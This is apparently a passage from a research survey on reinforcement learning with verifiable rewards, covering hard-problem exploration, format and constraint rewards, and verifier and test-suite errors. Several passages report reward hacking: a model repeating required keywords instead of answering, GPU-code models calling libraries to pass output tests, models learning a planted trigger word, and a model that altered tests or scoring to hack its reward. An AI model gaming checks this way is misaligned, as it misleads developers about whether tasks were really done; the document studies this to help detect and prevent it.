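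Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B started with 19 mechanisms between them on which no sample was correct, and RLVR taught only 3 of these. Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 mechanisms on which its starting pass rate was below 0.5%, and all 10 on which it was above 10%. Only about half of the rare early correct solutions still worked with new numbers, so even these successes overstated what the models could do. Another 200 training steps on eight mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had not learned taught it none of them. On seven of the eight, none of roughly 8,500 samples earned a reward.

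Ran and colleagues took 17 mechanisms that reinforcement learning had failed to teach Qwen3-8B and randomly assigned each one zero, one, two or four worked examples for supervised fine-tuning. After the same reinforcement learning, accuracy was 61 points higher on mechanisms with examples than on those without. The experiment was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 to 83 points. Fine-tuning on one example raised average accuracy to only 3.3%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 55%. The example seems to have made correct answers just common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce them.

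When a model keeps failing a problem, hints work better than making its samples more random. Qu and colleagues found that ordinary training eventually produced some reward on about 6% of the problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. Bonuses for varied output, looser limits on updates and direct training for pass@k did no better. Hints did help. Each hint was the opening of a human-written solution, if possible just long enough for the model to finish correctly at least once, and the model trained on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. It also improved on the problems without hints, though less when the instructions told it not to restate any of the hint, perhaps because restating the hint gives practice in steps that the model must later find alone.

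A curriculum changes the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorted problems by how many samples a model needed for its first success, up to 256. Each of three rounds fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near its limit, then trained it with GRPO. Across the five base models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases, but failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

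However, some of the base scores look suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500, half the score Wu and colleagues measured for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the gain may therefore come from something other than better mathematical ability, such as better answer formatting. "Whether training adds ability or sharpens it" describes a more controlled experiment on training at the edge of a model's competence.

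Partial credit can create differences in reward within a group without any example solutions. *T1* (2026) trained agents on long tasks in a computer terminal. Complete successes were too rare to learn from, so it rewarded each check an attempt passed. If four attempts pass 2, 3, 3 and 6 of ten checks, an all-or-nothing reward gives all four zero, but partial credit favours the last attempt. *RLVP* (2026) instead proposes scoring how an agent works, with a bonus for running tests or making measurable progress and a penalty for destructive commands or editing the test files. With either method, the agent may learn to collect the easy points without finishing the task.

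### When the wrong procedure earns rewards

Even with plenty of mixed groups, training may reinforce the wrong method. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse reasoning as a chain of steps. At each step the model picks one of several fixed skills, and the verifier checks only the final answer. Whether training makes a skill more likely at a given step depends on its task-advantage ratio:

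$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill not chosen at this step})}$$

If the model succeeds 30% of the time when it picks a skill and 20% when it doesn't, the ratio of the two success rates is 1.5, and training makes the skill more likely. If the ratio is below 1, training makes the skill less likely. The ratio depends on the problem and on how well the model handles the other steps.

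When the right skill has a clear advantage at every step and the wrong ones have none, the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. Barzilai and colleagues think most reasoning problems meet this condition, since each correct step improves the odds of success even if there are mistakes elsewhere.

In a parity problem, the model has to report whether a subset of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, without being told which bits are in the subset. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one bit helps only if the decisions about all the others are correct too. With 20 bits, a correct decision about one bit raises the pass rate by only about two millionths of its value after a wrong decision, and the time needed to learn grows exponentially with the number of bits.

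In one respect, learning is easier in the theory than in practice, because the model trains only on successful answers and sampling is assumed to continue until one appears. The theory also keeps the skills themselves fixed, so training can only change how the model combines them.

A poor base model can reverse the advantage of the right step. In the paper's example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two digits. The right procedure is to write 1 twice, which the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 2 written twice when the prompt is 1, so this wrong procedure succeeds half the time. The verifier rejects all other outputs.

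Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability q at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability q, because the next digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1−q)/2. The advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2q/(1−q), which is above 1 only if q is greater than one third. Training leads to the right procedure and a pass rate of 100% if q is above one third, and to the wrong procedure and a pass rate of 50% if q is below it.

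Models with the same starting pass rate can finish training with different ones. A model with q = 0.25 and one with q = 0.42 both begin at 34%, but training takes the first to 50% and the second to 100%. At 50%, the first model always succeeds when the prompt is 1 and always fails when it is 2. Under GRPO, every group of answers would then be all correct or all wrong, so learning would stop.

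## Rewards for format and checkable instructions

A model can also solve a problem but receive no reward because it writes the answer in the wrong place. Many mathematics verifiers accept an answer only inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command for framing a result, so their scores depend on both solving the problem and putting the answer in the box. Following explicit constraints in a prompt, such as a word limit, required keywords or valid JSON (a standard text format for data), is another separate skill. Training improves these skills at very different speeds, so a large gain on a mathematics test may reflect little improvement in mathematical ability.

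### How a program scores form

A constraint checker takes only a few lines of code. This one scores a product description that should be valid JSON, contain at most 50 words and mention the battery at least twice:

```python
import json

def is_json(text):
    try:
        json.loads(text)
        return True
    except ValueError:
        return False

def constraint_reward(text):
    checks = [
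        is_json(text),                        # valid JSON
        len(text.split()) <= 50,              # at most 50 words
        text.lower().count("battery") >= 2,   # "battery" at least twice
    ]
    return sum(checks)
```

The function counts the rules that the text satisfies, so a text that satisfies two of the three gets partial credit. Returning `all(checks)` instead would give credit only for satisfying all three. Either way, the program tests only these three rules. The text `"battery battery"`, quotation marks included, is valid JSON and gets full marks.

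A combined reward for mathematics can give one point for a readable answer and another for the right value:

```python
def maths_reward(text, reference):
    answer = last_boxed(text)     # None if there is no \boxed{...}
    if answer is None:
        return 0
    return 1 + int(same_value(answer, reference))
```

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) adds a format point in the same way, but it trains without reference answers, so its other term is the share of the group's samples that give the same answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) use questions from many fields and give a reward of 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and a penalty of −0.5 if the verifier finds no final answer.

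Suppose a GRPO group contains four samples, and the combined reward above scores them:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, in a box | 2 | +1.51 |
| Wrong answer, in a box | 1 | +0.30 |
| Right answer, in a sentence | 0 | −0.90 |
| Wrong answer, in a sentence | 0 | −0.90 |

The update makes the wrong boxed answer more likely and the right unboxed answer less likely. This problem remains if the format point is dropped, because the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the right unboxed answer gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. A verifier that checks only the box therefore trains format even without an explicit format reward.

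Format rewards can also keep a model writing out its reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model trained on a sequence puzzle with a reward for the answer alone soon dropped its chain of thought and gave terse answers. Adding a format reward kept its responses closer to their original length. Both versions remained poor at naming the exact sequence behind the answer, so the format reward didn't make the model good at the puzzle.

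### Why models learn format quickly

The base model usually produces the required format some of the time, so many groups of sampled responses contain both correctly and incorrectly formatted ones. The check is exact and the same format works for every problem, so each problem in a batch pushes the model in the same direction. When correct formatting earns a separate reward, this includes problems the model can't solve.

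Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with 128 problems per step and eight samples per problem. More than 85% of the total improvement came in about the first 15 steps, or roughly 15,000 samples. A run that rewarded only format kept pace over those steps with one that rewarded correct answers, then levelled off.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points in a GRPO run. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits this activity into features that people can often interpret. The features that grew most were active on arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

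The researchers then added these features to the original model's activity, without any training. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for the trained model. The share both wrapped and correct rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of the wrapper changed only modestly, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required wrapper. Longer training also improved the answers themselves, and after 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of the wrapper had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%.

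How much a model gains from training on a format depends on which format it already prefers. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its score rose by 69 points when the prompt and reward required the answer after four hash signs, but by only 7 when they required it in a box. The two runs ended at similar scores, so nearly all of the difference in gains came from their starting scores. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which was initially poor at both formats, gained about 30 points with either.

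### Many constraints at once, and unfamiliar ones

Constraints change from prompt to prompt, so a model can't satisfy them all by learning a single habit. Each added constraint also makes full compliance less likely. If a model obeys each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, it obeys all five in 8% of samples. If the constraints are unfamiliar and it obeys each 20% of the time, it obeys all five in 0.03%. Under an all-or-nothing reward, only about one in every 200 groups of 16 samples would then contain a success.

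In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) gave five existing models prompts with up to five constraints. The models obeyed every constraint in 6% to 26% of their responses. Of these successful responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% were to prompts with five.

Pyatkin and colleagues therefore give partial credit by using a weighted sum over a response's constraints. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses written feedback instead. When nearly all samples in a group fail, the model reads its failed attempts together with critiques of them and writes improved versions. A successful version then replaces one of the failed samples in the group. Huang, Cheng and colleagues report gains on instruction following, mathematics and code.

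The standard test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint and 541 prompts, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). Developers often generate training data from the same 25 types, and by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can also follow new constraints. It has 58 other types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions or writing every third word in French. Its 300 prompts combine these constraints with real, previously unreleased user requests, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

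For training, the researchers wrote 29 further constraint types and combined them with the 25 from IFEval. They ran GRPO for about 2,000 steps with 16 samples per prompt. The scores before and after were:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
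| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

Tülu gained more points on IFBench (19) than on IFEval (11). But training removed 59% of its errors on IFEval, whose constraint types it had been trained on, and only 26% of its errors on IFBench. Gains also varied within IFBench. Tülu's score rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about word choice, but only from 45% to 53% on counting constraints.

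After training, Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning scored 53.7% on IFBench, 8 points more than the instruction-tuned version scored after its training. The researchers credit the reasoning it wrote before its answers. But the two runs also differed in starting model, prompt template and length limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Gains can be much smaller on new constraints than on familiar ones. In a separate experiment on Tülu, Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods used the same prompts and checkers. GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% to 79.7%) but by only 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%). A researcher who tested only on IFEval would greatly overestimate GRPO's advantage on new instructions.

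Variety in the training data helped. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three. IFEval scores were lower when the numerical limits in the training constraints did not overlap with those in the test (for example, a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test) than when the two ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test limits worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better.

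Models can also game constraint rewards. One training prompt contained a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview" and several other keywords. The trained model didn't answer the question and instead repeated the keywords over and over. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

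To remedy this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a learned reward model. A response that had earned a positive constraint reward gained 1 point if the reward model also rated it highly and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%. The researchers describe the resulting loss of instruction following as slight, but the IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, erasing most of the gain from training.

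### Separating format from mathematics

Researchers can measure how much of a mathematics gain is format without training anything again. They save the outputs of the base and trained models on the same problems and score them twice. A strict program reads only the required place, and a lenient one also accepts an answer stated elsewhere in the text. Then:

$$\text{strict gain} = \text{lenient gain} + \text{format gain}$$

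On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 64.3 points under Chang and colleagues' strict scoring and 4.6 under their lenient scoring. The other 59.7 points, or 93% of the gain under strict scoring, came from putting answers after four hash signs (####).

The lenient program can also make mistakes. If it takes the last number in a response, it may credit a number that the model did not give as its answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people judge 625 responses from three experiments. By their judgments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's correct answers rose by 2 to 5 points, depending on how unclear cases are counted. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −27 to +30 points. Even so, the gain under strict scoring exceeded the human-judged gain by at least 34 points.

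Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in several ways, using 5,000 prompts each time, and sorted its wrong answers on MATH-500 into format errors, where the reasoning was right but the answer was misformatted, and reasoning errors. Across four runs, two with RLVR and two with a learned reward model, format errors fell from 1.8% of problems to 0.4–0.8%, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6–21.6%. In the RLVR run on mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 8.2 points, with 1.2 points from fewer format errors and 7.0 from fewer reasoning errors.

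The figure for reasoning may be somewhat high. A language model did the first sorting, and the researchers then counted degenerate outputs, such as endless repetition, as reasoning errors. A model that only learned to stop repeating itself would therefore seem to reason better. However, the researchers checked every remaining format error by hand.

Yin and colleagues attribute early scores from the same setup mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. After one pass through the mathematics prompts, the model scored 7.3% on HumanEval, the Python test, far below the base model's 58.5%. After five passes, it scored 81.1%.

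Format can also account for apparent gains outside mathematics. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took published models that had been trained by RLVR, mainly on mathematics, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. On 500 science questions, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's measured accuracy by 30.6 points when the scoring program read only boxed answers. For the same outputs, the gain was 9.8 points with a second program that also read answers stated in the text, and 1.0 point with a third, copied from another public repository. The third program also recognized options that the base model had written on a line of their own, which the second had missed, so even the 9.8-point gain was too high.

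These measurements give very different shares for format:

| Trained model | Test | Strict gain | Gain in answers | Share due to format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Yin and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (Chang and colleagues) | GSM8K | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct (Chang and colleagues) | GSM8K | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct (Chang and colleagues) | GSM8K | 19.8 | 4.1 | 80% |
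| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Chang and colleagues) | GSM8K | 13.9 | −0.2 | All of it |
| Four 7B models, average (Lyu) | Multiple choice | 22.5 | 4.0 | 82% |

Format accounts for a small share of the gain when the base model already reports its answers in the required form. On mathematics tests, Lyu found that both base and trained models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers, and the format gain was close to zero. It was also small (2%) for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, because that base model boxed nearly every answer when asked. This was a single model trained with a different recipe, so the result can't show whether size was the reason.

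Improving the prompt is another easy check. With one worked example in the prompt, the strict score of the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 11% to 56%, and the gain from training shrank from 64 points to 17. The section "Noise, baselines and sampling budgets" has more on base scores lowered by parsing failures.

Training on format alone provides a different kind of evidence. Xin and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any answer that parsed as valid mathematics, right or wrong. In another version they added a length term, which was highest at half the token limit and fell to −1 at the limit, so that the model learned to finish before the cut-off. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another school competition:

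| Starting model | Before | Trained on correctness | Trained on format | Trained on format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B, based on Mistral | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Rewarding format alone produced 91% of the gain from rewarding correctness for the 7B Qwen model, but 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral. Xin and colleagues state that rewarding format and length together achieves over 90% of the performance of correctness training in every model family. That figure compares final scores, which include what the model could do before training. As a share of the gain, the figure is 85% for OctoThinker and 78% for the larger Qwen model.

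These results show that much of the gain didn't require information about which answers were right. The gain may still reflect more than a change in format, since a model that learns to write orderly solutions of moderate length may also make fewer mistakes. Checking this would require rescoring the outputs. "Wrong rewards that still raise scores" covers format-only rewards alongside random and incorrect ones.

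### When mathematics training weakens instruction following

Training a model to give answers in one format can make it use that format even when asked for another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after four hash signs in 95% of responses when asked to. Chang and colleagues then trained it to put answers in a box, in five separate runs with different random seeds. When they again asked for hash signs, the share of responses that used them had fallen by 35, 36, 70 and 74 percentage points in four of the runs and risen by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses that didn't follow the request used a box instead, and rewording the request didn't help. A test that asked only for boxes would have missed the problem, because all the trained models used a box almost every time when asked.

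The damage doesn't always occur. Models trained to use hash signs still switched to boxes on request. When Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-2 with JSON and XML, which it already handled in over 97% of responses, the choice of training format changed how often it followed each request by less than one point.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a benchmark that adds one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints in only 51% of its responses. Most models also solved fewer problems with the constraints than without them. Qwen3-4B, for example, dropped from 68% to 59%. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length, and found that fewer than 25% of open models' reasoning traces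 complied.

Fu and colleagues also compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, which helps show whether training caused the low scores. The reasoning models did worse on IFEval. The researchers report that both supervised fine-tuning on long solutions and reinforcement learning weaken instruction following, and that the effect grows as the reasoning gets longer. They suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Limiting its length improved instruction following but reduced accuracy.

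*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should include instructions or format in the reward, or at least test instruction following separately. Other results suggest that a model can both reason well and follow instructions. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu on constraints, its GSM8K score fell only from 84.3% to 83.2%. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve instruction following in models that already reasoned well, and the models maintained their reasoning performance.

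This is better evidence that constraint rewards can repair instruction following than that they prevent its loss, because Pyatkin and colleagues started from a general chat model and Ren and colleagues from finished reasoning models. A test of prevention would repeat the same mathematics training run with and without constraint rewards. It would need several seeds, since one of Chang and colleagues' five runs showed no loss of instruction following.

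## Rewards for mathematics and code, and errors in the checker

A verifier can misgrade an answer even when the model puts it in the requested place. Rule-based mathematics verifiers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while code tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and the two errors affect training differently.

### Checking a mathematical answer

A rule-based mathematics verifier usually works in three stages:

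1. It extracts the final answer, for example the contents of the last box.
2. It normalises the text by removing spaces, dollar signs and the commas in large numbers, and by rewriting equivalent notations in a single form.
3. It compares the result with the reference. If the texts differ, computer algebra software subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.

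Suppose the reference is $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}$ and the model answers $1/\sqrt{2}$. The texts differ even after normalisation, but subtracting one expression from the other gives zero, so the verifier accepts the answer. Algebraic checking is less useful when equality depends on context. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of an angle of 0.5π, which equals 90°. A program that drops the degree sign compares 1.57 with 90 and rejects a correct answer.

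Small choices in how developers configure a verifier greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the configuration. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answers.

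A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Asked to simplify 16/64, a model might cancel the two sixes and write 1/4, which is correct. Training then makes such cancelling more likely, although the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. This is a false positive if the designers want to reward sound reasoning, but not if they only want to reward right answers. The error rates below count only wrong final answers.

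### Rules or a language model

Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on a strong model's answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. They accepted as few as 78% on the hardest set and less than 60% on general science questions. One verifier also rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

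A language model can recognise that 3 hours is the same as 180 minutes, but it also tends to accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates:

| Verifier | Test material | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% |

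AceMath-7B-RM is a learned verifier that is not lenient, but a model that grades its own work can be extremely lenient. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that such a verifier caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers to olympiad problems.

A hybrid verifier applies the rules first and uses a language model to check only the answers the rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with rules alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 26% more training time. On general science, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid led by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rule-based and model-based verifiers when the training answers were numbers or simple expressions,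 but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers can still be worse for training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model in their hybrid to judge answers. It then accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. Yet the best score after training with it was 55.6%, lower than with the original hybrid. The model in training had found patterns that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted. A different fine-tuned verifier, which gave verdicts without written reasoning, showed no sign of this problem.

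### Running code against tests

A code verifier runs the model's program in an isolated environment with a time limit, gives it test inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 40, 20]) == 20
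assert second_largest([5, 9]) == 5
```

This program passes all three tests and earns the full reward. But it returns 4 instead of 1 for `[4, 4, 1]`, and no test contains a repeated number.

Small test suites miss many wrong programs. A program that fails on 10% of inputs passes three randomly chosen tests 73% of the time, but almost never passes 100. Rarer errors can go undetected even with a large suite, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time. Well-chosen edge cases catch more errors per test than random inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization* found that 9% to 18% of wrong programs passed the public tests. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's test suite 80-fold lowered models' measured pass@k by up to 19% to 29%.

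Tests can also reject correct programs. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model wrote new tests to repair weak test suites, but 62% of its tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

The reward can require a program to pass every test or give credit for each test passed. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to write GPU code, requires matching outputs on all five random inputs. Partial credit can help on hard problems, and *Think2SQL*, which studies models that write database queries, found that a more graded reward worked significantly better than an all-or-nothing one. But partial credit can give the worse attempt a higher reward. If the right output is "no" for eight of ten test inputs, a program that always prints "no" earns 0.8, while a serious attempt with one small bug might earn 0.3.

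### What errors do to the reward

Let p be the model's pass rate under a perfect verifier, f the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the real verifier accepts) and m the false negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). Right answers earn a reward with probability 1 − m and wrong answers with probability f, so the expected reward is:

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f \;=\; f + (1-f-m)\,p$$

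Take a verifier with f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, and a hard problem with p = 0.05. Rewarded right answers make up 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% of all samples, and rewarded wrong answers make up 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. The problem therefore pays out 13.5% of the time, and 70% of those rewards go to wrong answers. The same verifier on easier and harder problems gives:

| True pass rate | Samples rewarded | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | Learning speed compared with a perfect verifier |
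|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 93% | 23% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% | 45% |
| 50% | 45% | 11% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 1.4% | 47% |

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives the model of GRPO used for the last column, which assumes large groups and random errors. On average, the reward for a right answer is 1 − f − m higher than for a wrong one, or 0.7 here, whatever the pass rate. GRPO then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a hard problem, a perfect verifier gives nearly all samples zero, so the standard deviation is small and the rare right answer gets a very large advantage. False positives increase the standard deviation and shrink that advantage.

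The checker's errors therefore do more harm on hard tasks, mainly because of false positives. At a pass rate of 5%, learning would run at 56% of full speed if the checker made only its false positives, and at 89% if it made only its false negatives. At a pass rate of 90%, the figures are 94% and 53%, so false negatives cause most of the slowdown. But by then the model has less left to learn, and nearly all rewards go to right answers.

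On hard tasks with a 5% pass rate, 38% of groups of eight answers contain no right answer but at least one rewarded wrong answer. Only 28% contain a rewarded right answer.

The formula also explains why a very high precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) can be misleading. A verifier with f = 0.01 and m = 0.14 has a precision of 99.6% if three quarters of the answers it checks are right, but only 46% if 1% of them are right.

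### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

If the verifier's errors are random, every wrong answer has the same chance of a reward. The verifier rewards different wrong answers from one group to the next, so their effects tend to cancel, and the model can't increase its reward by switching from one kind of wrong answer to another. Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer, such as its notation or a bug that the tests don't cover, and the verifier repeats the same mistake whenever that feature appears.

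Suppose a verifier accepts the 2% of wrong answers that share a certain feature, rejects all other wrong answers, and rejects 20% of right answers at random. Its f is only 0.02, so it looks better than the verifier in the table. But a wrong answer with the feature always earns 1, while a right answer earns 0.8 on average. Training will favour the feature, and as more wrong answers have it, f will rise toward 1. Even if the verifier accepted every right answer, right answers would earn no more than wrong answers with the feature.

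Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues that planted such errors in the verifier for arithmetic tasks. With an accurate verifier, the model reached a pass@1 of 85.6%. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing a particular trigger word, pass@1 fell to 0.6%. With a different trigger, pass@1 levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because right answers earned more reward. How often the model produced the trigger before training also mattered, for the same reason that starting pass rates matter for right answers.

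Learning to trigger such errors is a form of reward hacking. In GPU programming, for example, a model can call an existing library to do the main computation it was asked to write. The output is correct, so tests of the output can't catch this. Woo and colleagues examined two published models fine-tuned for GPU programming and found that they produced more invalid programs of this kind than their base models did. In their own training, they rewarded a program only if it also passed a rule-based check and a language model's review of whether it did the required work.

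A common sign of reward hacking is that the training reward keeps rising while a separate, more careful check of the same answers shows no improvement. In the experiment with the fine-tuned mathematics verifier, the two measures diverged after about 450 steps. The risk is greater if the model can change the tests or the program that scores it. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small model in one such experiment eventually hacked the reward in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems properly.

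Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous because the model gets no reward for them. It can often avoid them by writing its answers in a form that the verifier accepts. Some of the measured gain then comes from a change of notation, much like the format gains described in "Rewards for format and checkable instructions".

### An experiment with leaky tests

Thin test suites make systematic errors, since they accept the same wrong program every time it appears. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this harms training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparison and the success criterion before collecting the results.

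Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One version used the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang then scored the trained models on 292 other tasks, using the larger test sets.

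The model trained on the larger test sets scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to +0.74 points, well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for calling the harm small. Yet the average reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. A developer watching only the training reward would have mistaken this difference for a real improvement.

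About 15% of the rewards from the original tests went to programs that failed the extra tests, and this share stayed roughly constant. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and found that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs was therefore closer to 7%.

The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow with training. It didn't grow over 800 steps in two other model families either, although the test for growth was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them. These bugs were also varied and specific to each task, so there was no single trick for the model to learn.

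This is good evidence that ordinary weak tests need not ruin training, but it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and very short tasks. Larger models might find weaknesses that these could not. The total gains were small, about 2 to 3 points on the MBPP tasks and under 2 on the rest, so a limit of 1.5 points would have allowed the weak tests to remove most of the improvement. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.74 points, is about a third of the average gain.

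The experiment also suggests a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the base model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The counts predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the rewards for programs that fail the extra tests.

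### How much noise training tolerates

Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier needs to be. Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy, as long as Youden's index (1 minus the verifier's false positive and false negative rates) is above zero. In their theory, accuracy then eventually reaches 100%. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. They randomly flipped rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, and its accuracy rose, stalled or fell as predicted.

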